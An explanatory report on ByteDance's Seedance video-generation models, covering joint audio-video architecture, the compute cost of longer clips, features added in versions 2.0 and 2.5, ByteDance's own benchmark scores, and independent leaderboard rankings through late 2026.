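Seedance 1.5 pro generates video and sound with a transformer that has one branch for each. What ByteDance calls the cross-modal joint module passes information between the branches during generation. The paper does not describe this module in any detail, but similar systems from other developers show how such a link can work and what can go wrong.

The simplest way to make a character talk is to generate a silent video and add a voice afterwards, but the lip movements then aren't timed to any particular sentence. Lips close for "b", "p" and "m" and open wide for "ah", so the sound model has to either fit the words to the existing movements or ignore them. Generating the sound first solves this problem for speech but creates one for other sounds, because the timing of a door slam, for example, is fixed before the video of the door exists.

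In a model with two linked branches, picture and sound both start as noise and become clear together. Early on, the timing of a "b" sound and of the lips closing is still undecided, so each step can move one towards the other. Generating picture and sound separately or one after the other makes precise timing difficult and often produces sound that doesn't suit the scene, according to *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Vivix.

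In the systems that Ma and colleagues examine, the link is a further attention step:

X ← X + g · CA(X, Y)

X stands for the tokens of one branch, say video, and Y for those of the other. CA is cross-attention, which picks out the parts of Y relevant to each token in X. The switch g is 1 when the branches should influence each other and 0 when the model is making only video or only sound. For a talking face, the sound tokens should mainly match the region around the mouth.

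That region is a small part of the picture, and most of the background has nothing to do with the speech. Ma and colleagues found that in Ovi, an open-source model with two branches, background parts of the picture were strongly linked to the last piece of sound, whatever it contained, and background sounds were linked to random places in the image. Their remedies include giving sound and picture tokens a common time scale and limiting each video frame to the sound close to it in time.

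None of this necessarily applies to Seedance. ByteDance says that version 1.5 pro follows a design called MMDiT, in which different kinds of token usually share one attention step, with no extra step to pass information between them. Ma and colleagues say such models often need to be trained from scratch on around a billion pairs of video and sound. ByteDance reports training on a large mixed collection, with tasks that include video with sound and silent video. It selected clips partly for how well sound and picture matched, and its captions describe both.

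The argument for generating the two together is convincing, but ByteDance has not published an experiment that isolates the benefit by training the same model with and without the link. The paper on 1.5 pro compares finished products from different companies, and those products differ in many other ways too.

ByteDance also used human ratings to train Seedance 1.5 pro, with reward models that score the quality of the sound as well as the picture and movement.

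### Why doubling the length is costly

The compression factors give an estimate of how many tokens a longer clip requires. At 720p, each compressed frame has 1280 ÷ 16 = 80 positions across and 720 ÷ 16 = 45 down, or 3,600 tokens. At 24 frames per second and a compression of 4 in time, each second of video has six compressed frames, or 21,600 tokens.

| Clip at 720p | Tokens | Pairs compared in full attention |
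|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 324,000 | about 105 billion |
| 30 seconds | 648,000 | about 420 billion |

Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs, because there are twice as many tokens and each is compared with twice as many others. This count covers only one layer in one step.

Seedance 1.0 avoids most of this work. Its spatial layers compare tokens only within a frame, so doubling a clip's length only doubles their computation. The temporal layers' computation still quadruples, but from a much lower starting point. ByteDance doesn't give the size of the windows. If each held 100 tokens per frame, one spatial and one temporal layer together would make about 4 billion comparisons for 15 seconds and 14 billion for 30 seconds, or about 3.4 times as many. Two layers with full attention would need 210 billion for the 15-second clip. Other parts of the network process each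 token separately, so their computation only doubles. Doubling the length should therefore multiply the total computation by between two and four. The base model also works at 480p, where a 15-second clip has only about 144,000 tokens.

ByteDance is not known to have published the compression factors for versions 2.0 and 2.5, so the table illustrates the problem and does not measure either model. But its frame rate and resolution are realistic. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) ran Seedance 2.5 through the official API at 720p and 24 frames a second for its experiments.

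Extension is appealing because of the same arithmetic. With full attention, generating a three-minute video in a single pass would need 144 times as many comparisons as generating a 15-second one, while six passes of 30 seconds need only 24 times as many. However, each pass can use only the information about earlier passes that the model carries over.

### What versions 2.0 and 2.5 added

For the later versions, ByteDance describes at length what users can do and says very little about how the model does it.

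| | Seedance 1.0 | Seedance 1.5 pro | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 4 in time, 16 in height and width | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Transformer | Spatial and temporal layers | Two branches and a linking module | "Unified" and "sparse" | Builds on the architecture of 2.0 |
| Training data and captions | Step by step | In outline | Not given | Not given |
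| Training stages | Step by step | In outline | Not given | Not given |
| Speed-up | More than 10 times, with methods | More than 10 times, in outline | A faster variant, without methods | Not given |

The only real hint about the design of version 2.0 is the word "sparse", which ByteDance Seed uses once, in the conclusion of its launch announcement. It could mean at least two things. The model may skip many of the comparisons between tokens, as version 1.0 already did to some extent when generating. Or it may consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which are active for any one token. Both save computing, but only the second would mean that the model is much larger than the computing it uses suggests. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* therefore lists the architecture, size, training data and methods of version 2.0 as undisclosed.

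"Unified" means that a single request can combine text, images, video and sound, and use them for different purposes. A user might take a dance from a video and the dancer from a photograph, or combine the style of one image with a character from another. *Seedance 2.0* lists 22 such kinds of input and marks 20 as supported. One of the two unsupported kinds is for changing the sound of an existing video.

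Version 2.0 can also continue any video the user uploads, whereas Google's Veo 3.1 could extend only videos it had generated itself. ByteDance's tests also include generating what happened before a clip begins.

ByteDance has not published how the model does this. The model may use a mask like the one in version 1.0. If that mask can mark the first frame as given, it could also mark the last second of an existing clip, and the model would fill in what comes next. An edit could work similarly, with everything outside the chosen seconds marked as given. But ByteDance may have used a quite different method for 2.0.

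Version 2.5 doubled the longest video it can generate in a single pass to 30 seconds and accepts about three times as many reference files, including 30 images instead of nine. The additional references probably also increase the computation each request needs. If the model converted reference images into tokens the way 1.0 converts frames, 30 images at 720p would add 108,000 tokens, as many as five seconds of video.

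ByteDance Seed's announcement of 2.5 includes a prompt that combines reference images with timestamps to direct a Peking opera scene. Three images show the characters and a fourth shows the stage. For the first five seconds, the prompt asks for a close-up of a warlord, then a camera move to his consort. From the sixth second, the camera circles her and follows her long sleeves, and from the eleventh, another warrior enters with a somersault. The prompt also rules out cuts. A user of version 1.0 could have described the same events but could not have supplied pictures of the three performers.

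A more unusual kind of reference is the clay render, a plain 3D animation without colours or textures. The user places simple grey figures in a scene and sets their movements and the camera's path. Seedance then adds surface detail and lighting. This suits people who already plan shots in 3D software, because an animation specifies a camera path far more precisely than a written description.

Green-screen editing works from real footage. In ByteDance's example, a footballer trains among obstacles in front of a green background. For the first four seconds the model turns the obstacles into rocks, tyres and crates. It then moves the player to a locker room and finally to an international match, with defenders in place of the training poles. Making the player's clothes, hair and lighting respond to each new place is harder than swapping the background, but ByteDance says the model does it.

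张 reports in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速* that timestamps can also direct changes to a clip's sound. This seems to fill one of the two gaps in version 2.0. 张 also reports that version 2.5 handles more than ten languages.

All the evidence for these abilities comes from announcements and selected examples. These show what the product accepts and what ByteDance intends it to do, but not how often requests succeed or whether the longer clips come from a new design, more computing or longer training clips.

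### Seedance Space

Seedance Space, the headset model that ByteDance built on version 2.5, has to produce a view for each eye, which ordinary video doesn't require. The brain judges distance from the small differences between the two views, so those differences have to be right for every object in every frame. Running an ordinary model once for each eye would produce two different scenes.

A 180-degree view also spreads the available pixels over a wide picture. PICO, the headset's maker, says the model uses a projection that concentrates detail in the centre, where it claims "16K-class" sharpness. Lignel notes that ByteDance has published no technical report for the model and hasn't said whether it runs on the headset or on remote servers. According to 每经网, the website of the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, consumers can request a scene with a single sentence in an app called PICO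 Story, and professionals get a desktop program.

In September, *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report about a Seedance-based model for PICO headsets that would run in the cloud with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. This may or may not be the same project as Seedance 3.0. A model that reacts to the viewer in real time would be a much bigger technical step than one that makes films for later viewing. Seedance 1.0 took about eight seconds to generate each second of full-HD video, though on a single modest chip.

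### Limits that a successor would face

Clip length remains the most obvious limit. To generate longer clips, ByteDance could compress the video more strongly to get fewer tokens, but the decoder would then have less information for reconstructing the image, and small faces and lettering would lose detail first. It could skip more comparisons between tokens, at the risk that a coat or a room no longer matches how it looked 20 seconds earlier. Or it could use more computing and charge more. Generating longer clips in one pass also requires longer training clips, and unbroken stretches of good footage are rarer than short ones.

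Extension avoids these drawbacks, but *Seedance 2.0* names it as the model's weakest reference task and reports continuations in which the colours shifted, characters went missing or the same character appeared twice. Such errors can build up because each new pass starts from the output of the last one. ByteDance says that Seedance 2.5 keeps characters and settings consistent through several rounds, but its announcement includes no measurements.

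Higher resolution increases the computation required, just as greater length does. With the compression of version 1.0, a 4K frame would have nine times as many tokens as a 720p frame, and 30 seconds of 4K video would have 5.8 million tokens. ByteDance nevertheless offers 4K for both 2.0 and 2.5. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* describes the 4K output of 2.0 as "native", which would normally mean that the model generates it without a separate upscaling program. Version 2.0 could still use a refiner like the one in version 1.0.

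Scenes with several people are difficult for both picture and sound. The model has to keep each person's face, costume and position distinct while they touch or pass in front of one another, and if they talk, it has to match each voice to the right mouth. The paper on 2.0 reports lip-sync errors with several speakers and continued difficulty combining a picture of a person with a recording of a voice. Cuts add to the difficulty. In *CAST-Bench* (2026), version 2.0's score fell from 78.03 to 69.97 as the number of requested shots rose from one to nine.

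Physical errors may be the hardest to remove. The training that ByteDance describes doesn't teach the laws of motion directly. The model learns patterns from clips, and the reward models give higher scores to movement that looks right to people. This works well for walking or pouring water, which appear in many videos, but there are far fewer examples of a rare acrobatic lift or a collision between several objects. In July ByteDance still listed the physical plausibility of complex motions as one of the things version 2.5 needed to improve.

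## What ByteDance's own tests show

Seedance 2.0 came first in every overall comparison that ByteDance published, with its largest leads in motion and sound. In the detailed results, however, about one text-to-video clip in seven did not follow its prompt well enough to count as usable, and Google's Veo 3.1 was much better at extending a video. These figures come from the technical paper *Seedance 2.0*, which also quotes public votes as of 8 April 2026, so they describe the competition in April, before ByteDance released version 2.5.

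### How the test works

ByteDance tests its video models on SeedVideoBench, its own collection of prompts and scoring rules. The first edition, from June 2025, had 300 prompts for text-to-video and 300 for image-to-video, according to *Seedance 1.0*. The team based the prompts on an analysis of real users' requests and wrote the scoring rules with film directors. The edition for Seedance 1.5 pro added sound, and its raters came from film production, cinematography and design.

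For SeedVideoBench 2.0, ByteDance also brought in raters from advertising and game production. It added tasks in which the model has to use reference files, edit a video or extend one. Some tasks combine two of these, such as replacing a person in a video with someone from a picture.

Most scores run from 1 to 5. In the first edition, 1 meant the rater was extremely dissatisfied and 5 meant fully satisfied. Two of the reference-to-video measures run from 1 to 3.

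ByteDance divides the scoring into two tracks. Software measures qualities the company considers objective, such as stability of motion. Experts judge subjective qualities, such as beauty, without knowing which model made the clip. The paper doesn't specify which track produced which published score. The omission matters most for motion, where Seedance 2.0 did best, because software may have supplied part of that score.

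The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or raters either, but its percentages suggest how many clips were rated. All nine published picture-quality rates for Seedance 2.0's text-to-video clips correspond to whole numbers out of 326. For example, 97.55% is 318 out of 326. The image-to-video rates likewise fit a total of 278 clips. Each clip therefore probably received a single score, either from one rater or by agreement among several.

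The rates for Sora 2 Pro are consistent with a total of 315 clips, and those for Veo 3.1 with 289. ByteDance seems to have had no usable result from these models for some prompts, perhaps because the models refused them, so the averages may cover slightly different sets of prompts.

### Text-to-video results

| Average score, 1 to 5 (April 2026) | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro | Seedance 1.5 pro |
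|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.69 | 2.39 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.65 | 2.91 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 2.92 | 2.69 |

Kling is the Chinese company Kuaishou's video model. ByteDance also tested the older Kling 2.6, which scored below Kling 3.0 on all six qualities.

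Seedance 2.0's lead is smallest in aesthetics, where Kling 3.0 is only 0.31 points behind. In matching sound to picture, no other company's model comes within 0.9 points. Seedance 2.0 also scored much higher than ByteDance's previous model, 1.5 pro, especially in motion, where 1.5 pro was the worst of the six models tested and the score rose by 1.36 points.

ByteDance also reports the shares of clips it calls usable (a score of at least 3), satisfying (at least 4), and delightful (5).

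| Motion in text-to-video (April 2026) | Usability rate (3 or more) | Satisfaction rate (4 or more) | Delight rate (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 97.55% | 67.18% | 10.43% |
| Kling 3.0 | 82.82% | 28.22% | 0.61% |
| Veo 3.1 | 67.13% | 6.57% | 0% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 65.08% | 6.98% | 0% |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 46.93% | 1.23% | 0% |

The rates overlap, since every delightful clip is also satisfying and usable. If there were 326 clips, 34 of Seedance 2.0's scored 5 for motion, 185 scored 4, 99 scored 3 and 8 scored lower. The average is then 3.75, as in the first table.

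Calling a score of 3 "usable" is generous, because 3 is the middle of the scale. A director who is neither pleased nor displeased with a clip may well run the model again. The satisfaction rate is probably closer to what a professional would want, and by that measure a third of Seedance 2.0's clips fell short on motion alone.

The choice of threshold can change which model scores higher. In aesthetics, 96.93% of version 1.5 pro's clips were usable, slightly more than version 2.0's 96.32%. But 21.78% of version 1.5 pro's clips were satisfying, compared with 61.66% of version 2.0's.

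### Ten shots in a row

The chance that a whole clip works is more useful to a film-maker than a rate for one quality. For Seedance 2.0, the usability rates for the picture were 97.55% for motion, 84.97% for following the prompt and 96.32% for aesthetics. ByteDance doesn't report how many clips passed all three, but if the rates cover the same clips, the share must be between 78.84% and 84.97%.

The share of usable clips must be between about 79% and 85%, depending on how many clips fail on more than one quality. If none do, the failures add up to 2.45 + 15.03 + 3.68 = 21.16%, which leaves 78.84% usable. If every clip with poor motion or aesthetics also fails to follow its prompt, 84.97% are usable.

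If a scene needs ten clips and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all ten work on the first try is between 0.7884¹⁰ and 0.8497¹⁰, or 9% to 20%. Even with a model this good, a ten-clip scene will usually need some clips to be rerun, as people who use it in production also report.

Failed attempts are not very expensive by this standard. A usable clip takes 1.18 to 1.27 attempts on average, so ten usable clips take about 12 or 13 attempts. At Higgsfield's spring price of $4.50 a clip, the failures would add $8 to $12 to a $45 bill.

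Kling 3.0 does much worse by the same calculation, because moderate differences in the pass rate for a single clip become large over a whole scene. Between 33% and 59% of its clips would pass on all three qualities, so ten usable clips would take 17 to 30 attempts. The chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.5% at best.

At most 51.23% of Seedance 2.0's clips can have satisfied the raters on all three qualities, because only that many satisfied them on following the prompt. At that rate, ten satisfying clips would take about 20 attempts and cost $88. If satisfaction with each quality were independent of the others, only 21% of clips would satisfy the raters on all three, and ten such clips would take 47 attempts and cost $212.

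A clip is even less likely to succeed if its sound must be usable too. ByteDance's usability rates for the three sound qualities were 93.75%, 93.30% and 83.93%. These rates seem to come from a separate set of prompts, but if they also applied to the first set, between 50% and 84% of clips would be usable in both picture and sound.

The real chance for a given scene could be well outside these ranges, because some kinds of shot fail far more often than others. Ten similar shots are therefore likely to succeed or fail together. The raters also scored each clip separately, so their scores don't measure whether an actor's face and coat would match from one clip to the next.

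### Where version 2.0 does badly

Seedance 2.0 was weaker in image-to-video. Its motion score was 3.35, compared with 3.75 in text-to-video, and fewer than half of its clips were satisfying on each of the three picture qualities. The prompts were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But image-to-video has the added difficulty of keeping the supplied picture intact while making things in it move.

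Seedance 2.0 received one of its lowest motion scores, 2.87, for everyday physical feedback, which presumably covers how ordinary objects react when someone handles or hits them. That was still the highest motion score of the six models in the category, followed by Kling 3.0 with 2.73. ByteDance acknowledges that stable motion in physical scenes is a challenge for every model.

Camera work is another weak point. For advanced camera movements in image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71 for motion, the same as Kling 3.0. It averaged 3.14 for following the prompt, the best of the six models. Elaborate camera moves are therefore likely to produce mediocre results in all six.

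Scenes with many people are also difficult. Group motion in image-to-video scored 3.00 for movement and 2.88 for following the prompt, where Seedance 2.0 did no better than version 1.5 pro. Interactions between subjects of the same type, such as two people, scored much higher, at 3.64 and 3.91. The difficulty seems to grow with the number of subjects the model has to track.

Scenes with several speakers score fairly well on average, despite the known lip-sync errors. In text-to-video, Chinese dialogue among several people scored 3.86 for how well the sound matched the picture, up from 2.36 for version 1.5 pro. In image-to-video, Chinese conversation scored 3.42, a little below the model's average of 3.54. Good averages are still possible with occasional serious errors, such as the wrong person's lips moving, which a viewer will notice at once.

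ByteDance reports no separate score for the consistency of multiple subjects, so its results don't show how often two characters swap clothes. Anyone who wants to make a video of a family or a football team needs to know this.

Rivals beat Seedance 2.0 in a few categories. In text-to-video, Sora 2 Pro was better at following abstract prompts (4.17 against 3.86) and framing instructions (3.50 against 3.13). Veo 3.1 was slightly better at following prompts for animals or objects that move like people. Seedance 2.0's lowest score for following a prompt was 2.71, for surreal motion.

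These category scores are based on very few clips. The 2.87 for everyday physical feedback is consistent with an average over 15 clips, and the scores for advanced camera movement are consistent with averages over 7. With 7 clips, a one-point change in one clip's score moves the average by 0.14. Small differences between models in one category therefore mean little, but the low scores for camera movement, physics and groups are more credible because nearly all the models scored poorly in them.

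### Reference files, editing and extension

In reference-to-video, Seedance 2.0 again had the best overall scores, ahead of Kling 3.0 and the related Kling O1, as well as Vidu Q2 Pro from the Chinese company ShengShu. Seedance led by 0.86 points in motion and by 0.66 in how closely the video matched the reference files. But its scores for carrying out the requested task varied greatly by type of task.

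| Task (April 2026) | Seedance 2.0, out of 3 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Take a subject from a video | 2.95 | Kling 3.0, 2.67 |
| Continue the plot of a video | 2.88 | None tested |
| Take a subject from images | 2.80 | Kling O1, 2.71 |
| Copy a movement | 2.60 | Kling 3.0, 2.20 |
| Copy a style | 2.57 | Vidu Q2 Pro, 2.15 |
| Combine a picture of a subject with a sound recording | 2.29 | Kling 3.0, 2.11 |
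| Edit a video | 2.20 | Kling O1, 2.29 |
| Extend a video seamlessly | 1.93 | Veo 3.1, 2.78 |

Seedance 2.0 was good at recognising which person or object to take from a reference. It got full marks for 95% of the clips in which the subject came from a video and 80% of those in which it came from images. It had much more difficulty combining a picture with a recording, averaging 2.37 out of 5 for how well the result matched the supplied material. The one rival that could attempt this task scored lower.

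The two leading models had different strengths when copying a movement with a user-supplied picture as the first frame. Kling 3.0 preserved the picture better, scoring 4.31 to Seedance 2.0's 2.71, but Seedance reproduced the movement better, scoring 2.64 out of 5 to Kling's 1.97. ByteDance explains that Kling keeps the frame almost unchanged and then produces less movement. Kling may have been the better choice for an advertiser whose product has to look exactly like the photograph.

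In editing, three models scored within 0.09 points of one another on following the instruction, with Seedance 2.0 third. This conflicts with ByteDance Seed's claim in the launch announcement that the model executed editing instructions more completely than others. Seedance 2.0 clearly led in leaving the rest of the video unchanged, scoring 3.75 out of 5 against 3.09 for Kling 3.0. All the models sometimes ignored an edit or changed something the user had not mentioned.

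The worst result was for seamless extension, in which the new footage has to follow directly from the old. Only 31.82% of Seedance 2.0's attempts got full marks, compared with 88.89% for Veo 3.1. The comparison is uneven because Veo was extending only its own videos, which may be easier, and its percentage could come from as few as nine clips. Even without the comparison, Seedance 2.0's score was low enough to worry anyone who wanted to make a long video by extension in April.

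Seedance 2.0 supports 20 of the 22 kinds of input on a list that ByteDance drew up itself, compared with 13 for Vidu Q2 Pro, 10 for Kling O1 and 9 for Kling 3.0. Seven of the entries are tasks that only Seedance can do. Kuaishou might have divided the tasks differently.

### The missing result on realism

ByteDance asked evaluators to distinguish Seedance 2.0's clips from real footage. It didn't publish the results, but used them to adjust the look of the model's videos. The paper gives neither the number of clips nor the share the evaluators identified correctly.

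Without that share, readers can't tell how often people would mistake the model's clips for real footage. The launch announcement describes some close-ups as indistinguishable from real filming, but also says "hyper-realism" still needs work.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), an outside study, untrained viewers judged 18 real clips and 18 generated ones. They correctly identified 79% of the image-to-video clips but only 43% of the text-to-video clips. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI. A high detection rate can therefore come partly from viewers' tendency to suspect any clip, so ByteDance would need to publish both kinds of error for its own study to be informative. The figures don't measure Seedance's realism because they group clips by technique and subject rather than by model.

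### How far to trust the results

ByteDance wrote the prompts, set the criteria and chose the rivals, and each of these choices can help its own model. The results may still be accurate, and blind scoring makes deliberate favouritism by the raters less likely.

The prompts reflect what ByteDance's users want. Of the 17 sound categories in text-to-video, four are specifically Chinese: dialects, conversations, variety shows and opera. Western models do badly in most of them. Without those four, Seedance 2.0's simple average for following sound instructions is 3.64 and Sora 2 Pro's is 3.14. The gap shrinks from 0.64 to 0.50 points, so the Chinese categories account for only part of the lead. Seedance's best score for sound was in English.

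Seedance's training may also favour it in this test, because the reward models for version 1.0 scored much the same qualities as SeedVideoBench. A model trained towards ByteDance's idea of good motion is likely to do well when ByteDance's experts rate motion. A studio with different tastes might rank the models differently.

ByteDance's comparison tables don't include Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which was Seedance 2.0's closest challenger in public votes, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. HappyHorse may have appeared too late for the test. The rivals also vary by task, and Sora 2 Pro, which did well at following text prompts, is absent from the image-to-video comparison.

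The paper also doesn't give the resolution or clip length for the rival models, or specify whether raters saw the first attempt or the best of several. These details could matter a good deal. For example, a 15-second clip has more time for errors to appear than an 8-second one.

At least one published number is odd. Kling 2.6 averages 0.56 for following instructions about animal sounds, on a scale that starts at 1. Either raters could give a zero or the number is a mistake. It affects one minor category of an older model, but it suggests nobody checked the tables very carefully.

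#### Changes from one edition to the next

ByteDance has also changed how it scores videos. In the second edition, it began to give more weight to lively movement, because slow motion was making some models' videos look more stable. It also relaxed its standard for following a prompt. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, a model may add details or dialogue if they serve the user's intention. Both changes are reasonable, but a customer who wants exactly what the prompt describes might give lower marks than ByteDance's raters.

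ByteDance's assessment of a model can change considerably from one edition of its tests to the next. In December 2025, it called version 1.5 pro's motion strongly competitive in a comparison that included Kling 2.6 and Veo 3.1. In April 2026, the same model had the lowest text-to-video motion score in a comparison that again included those two models. The new prompts may have been harder or the new raters stricter.

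Scores from different editions therefore can't be compared. A motion score of 4.2 for a later model, for example, would mean little next to the 3.75 for version 2.0 unless ByteDance had tested both on the same prompts. It did use the same prompts for versions 1.5 pro and 2.0, and that comparison is probably the most reliable part of the results. The choice of rivals doesn't affect it, and the improvement in motion is too large to come from a few lucky clips. ByteDance had an interest in showing progress, but it also had to publish poor scores for a model it was still selling.

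In the new edition, ByteDance also describes a measure of narrative quality, which covers camerawork, plot and visual style. It includes faults such as a camera crossing the line between two people, so that they seem to change sides. The published tables have scores for aesthetics and for prompts about editing rhythm, but none for narrative quality as a whole. Such a score would have been one of the most useful for people who want to tell stories with Seedance.

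### No scores for version 2.5

ByteDance has not published comparable results for Seedance 2.5. Its product page for version 2.0 has charts from what it calls internal benchmarks, but the page for version 2.5 has no performance section. In the launch announcement, ByteDance Seed claimed notable gains in image, sound and motion quality but gave no scores and named no rivals. The claim may be true, but it doesn't show whether extension, the weakest task in April, has improved.

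Some outside researchers have compared version 2.5 with their own systems. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026) compares it with a system that builds a reusable 3D scene, on 79 tests of longer videos. The 3D system was better at showing the requested events and keeping a long video coherent, while Seedance 2.5 made steadier transitions and kept closer to the described setting. Here too, the test was not independent, because the 3D system's developers ran it.

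## What public votes and independent tests show

The largest body of outside evidence on Seedance comes from blind votes, in which people watch two clips without knowing which models made them and pick the one they prefer. Seedance 2.0 led these votes in April 2026. By autumn, it was nearly tied with half a dozen rivals, and version 2.5 had no clear lead over 2.0. The votes don't measure much of what ByteDance added in 2.5 because they compare single short clips.

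### How votes become a score

Two websites run the main rankings. Arena, founded by UC Berkeley researchers, takes votes from the public. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, stopped counting public votes and now relies on screened evaluators. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, about one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. Evaluators can't vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. For clips with sound, the company asks them to wear headphones and evens out the volume so that no model wins by being louder.

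Both sites convert the votes into scores, and only the differences between scores matter. If one model is D points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win against that model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of votes against a rival with the same score, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. Artificial Analysis calculates the scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for finding the scores that best fit all the votes. It can therefore rank two models that few voters have compared directly, as long as both have faced the same rivals.

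Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one model's score as a reference. In June, its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* set Seedance 1.5 pro at 1000 and gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 1211. In late October, its image-to-video ranking, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, set Kling 3.0 at 1000 and gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 1121. Because the two rankings use different reference models, the 90-point difference doesn't mean that Seedance 2.0 got worse.

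The formula also reduces a model's quality to a single number. A model that is excellent at dialogue and poor at cartoons will get a middling score that depends on how many prompts of each kind the site uses. In its newest text-to-video test with sound, Artificial Analysis spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over ten uses and ten abilities, so architecture and property videos count as much as live-action film. A director would learn more from the company's separate rankings for each use.

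### The lead in April

On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 had an Arena score of 1450 for text-to-video, according to *Seedance 2.0*. Google's Veo 3.1 was next with 1371, 79 points behind. The formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.635) ≈ 0.61

So Seedance would be expected to win about 61 of every 100 comparisons with Veo. In image-to-video, it had 1449 points, 29 more than Grok Imagine, the video model from Elon Musk's xAI. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 54 of every 100 comparisons.

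The text-to-video scores had margins of error of ±15 for Seedance, which had received only 2,702 votes, and ±16 for Veo. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(15² + 16²), or about 22 points, which puts the gap between 57 and 101 points and Seedance's expected share of votes between 58% and 64%. In image-to-video, Seedance's margin of ±11 alone means its expected share could be anywhere from 53% to 56%. Seedance led on both tasks, but its image-to-video lead was so small that most viewers would need to see many clips to notice it.

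Arena gave Seedance a "rank spread" of 1 to 1. A rank spread is the range of places a model could hold given the margins of error. ByteDance took the figure to mean that the model was consistently top "across evaluation dimensions", but Arena's ranking has no separate dimensions because voters only choose the clip they prefer.

ByteDance also pointed out that Seedance won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, and inferred that motion and coherence matter more to viewers than resolution. This may be right, but the votes don't record people's reasons, and Seedance's sound could explain part of the lead.

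The lead over second place shrank because Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 joined the rankings in April. Later that spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* put Seedance 2.0 16 points ahead of HappyHorse in text-to-video on Arena, which corresponds to winning 52% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse led three of the four rankings, and Seedance led the other, image-to-video with sound.

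### From first place to sixth

| Arena, text-to-video, 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | Strongest rival | Expected share of votes for Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 1450 ± 15, first | Veo 3.1, 1371 ± 16 | 61% |
| 12 May | 1457 ± 9, first | HappyHorse-1.0, 1435 ± 9 | 53% |
| 10 June | 1466 ± 8, second | Gemini Omni Flash, 1527 ± 14 | 41% |
| Early September | 1479 ± 8, seventh | A newer Google model, 1515 ± 15 | 45% |

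The May figures come from Arena (2026) and the June figures from the blog Agentpedia. In September, Arena's *Text to video* listed two ByteDance models in sixth and seventh place, with 1482 and 1479 points. The seventh-place model had 52,864 votes and is almost certainly version 2.0, which already had 34,319 in June. The sixth-place model had 4,066 votes and is probably version 2.5.

Seedance 2.0's score rose by 29 points over these five months, but it fell six places because the models above it gained more. Scores are relative, so a model can gain points when weaker models join the ranking or when it keeps beating older ones.

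Google took the lead in June with Gemini Omni Flash, which first scored 1527 from only 2,649 votes. By September, Google held the top two places with 1515 and 1511 points. The second-place model had 21,934 votes, so it was probably Gemini Omni Flash with a more reliable score.

Alibaba, Germany's Black Forest Labs and Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, ranked between Google and ByteDance. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, reported on 7 September that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 had debuted in the top three. Wan then had about 1,200 votes and a margin of error of ±19.

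For the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranked Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. According to the headline, Chinese models are firmly in the top five for video, but the highest rank the article gives any of them is sixth.

### A seven-way tie

Artificial Analysis had the top models even closer together in late October, when it ranked them on image-to-video with sound.

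| Image-to-video with sound, late October 2026 | Score | Price per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1140 ± 16 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (Black Forest Labs) | 1138 ± 15 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1138 ± 17 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 (Google) | 1132 ± 17 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | 1127 ± 16 | $12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 ± 17 | $5.76 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1121 ± 18 | $22.45 |
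| HappyHorse-1.1 (Alibaba) | 1061 ± 17 | $10.80 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 1028 ± 17 | $24.00 |
| Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 1000 (reference) | $10.08 |

The top seven models are within 19 points of one another. The first should beat the seventh in only 53 of 100 comparisons, so their order means very little. PonPon, which sells access to video models, advises customers in its guide *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is a sensible rule for choosing a model, although a 30-point gap can be statistically significant with enough votes.

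The prices differ far more than the scores. A minute of Seedance 2.5 costs about seven times as much as a minute of MiniMax H3 and thirteen times as much as a minute of FLUX 3 Max. Artificial Analysis tested H3 at 768p and FLUX 3 Max at 720p, so the price comparison is less exact for customers who need full HD. But the evaluators saw the clips at those lower resolutions and still liked them as much as Seedance 2.5's.

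MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the Hailuo video app, also lets people download H3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a studio with suitable hardware could run H3 itself. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that an openly available model had reached the top three by November, which fits H3's position here.

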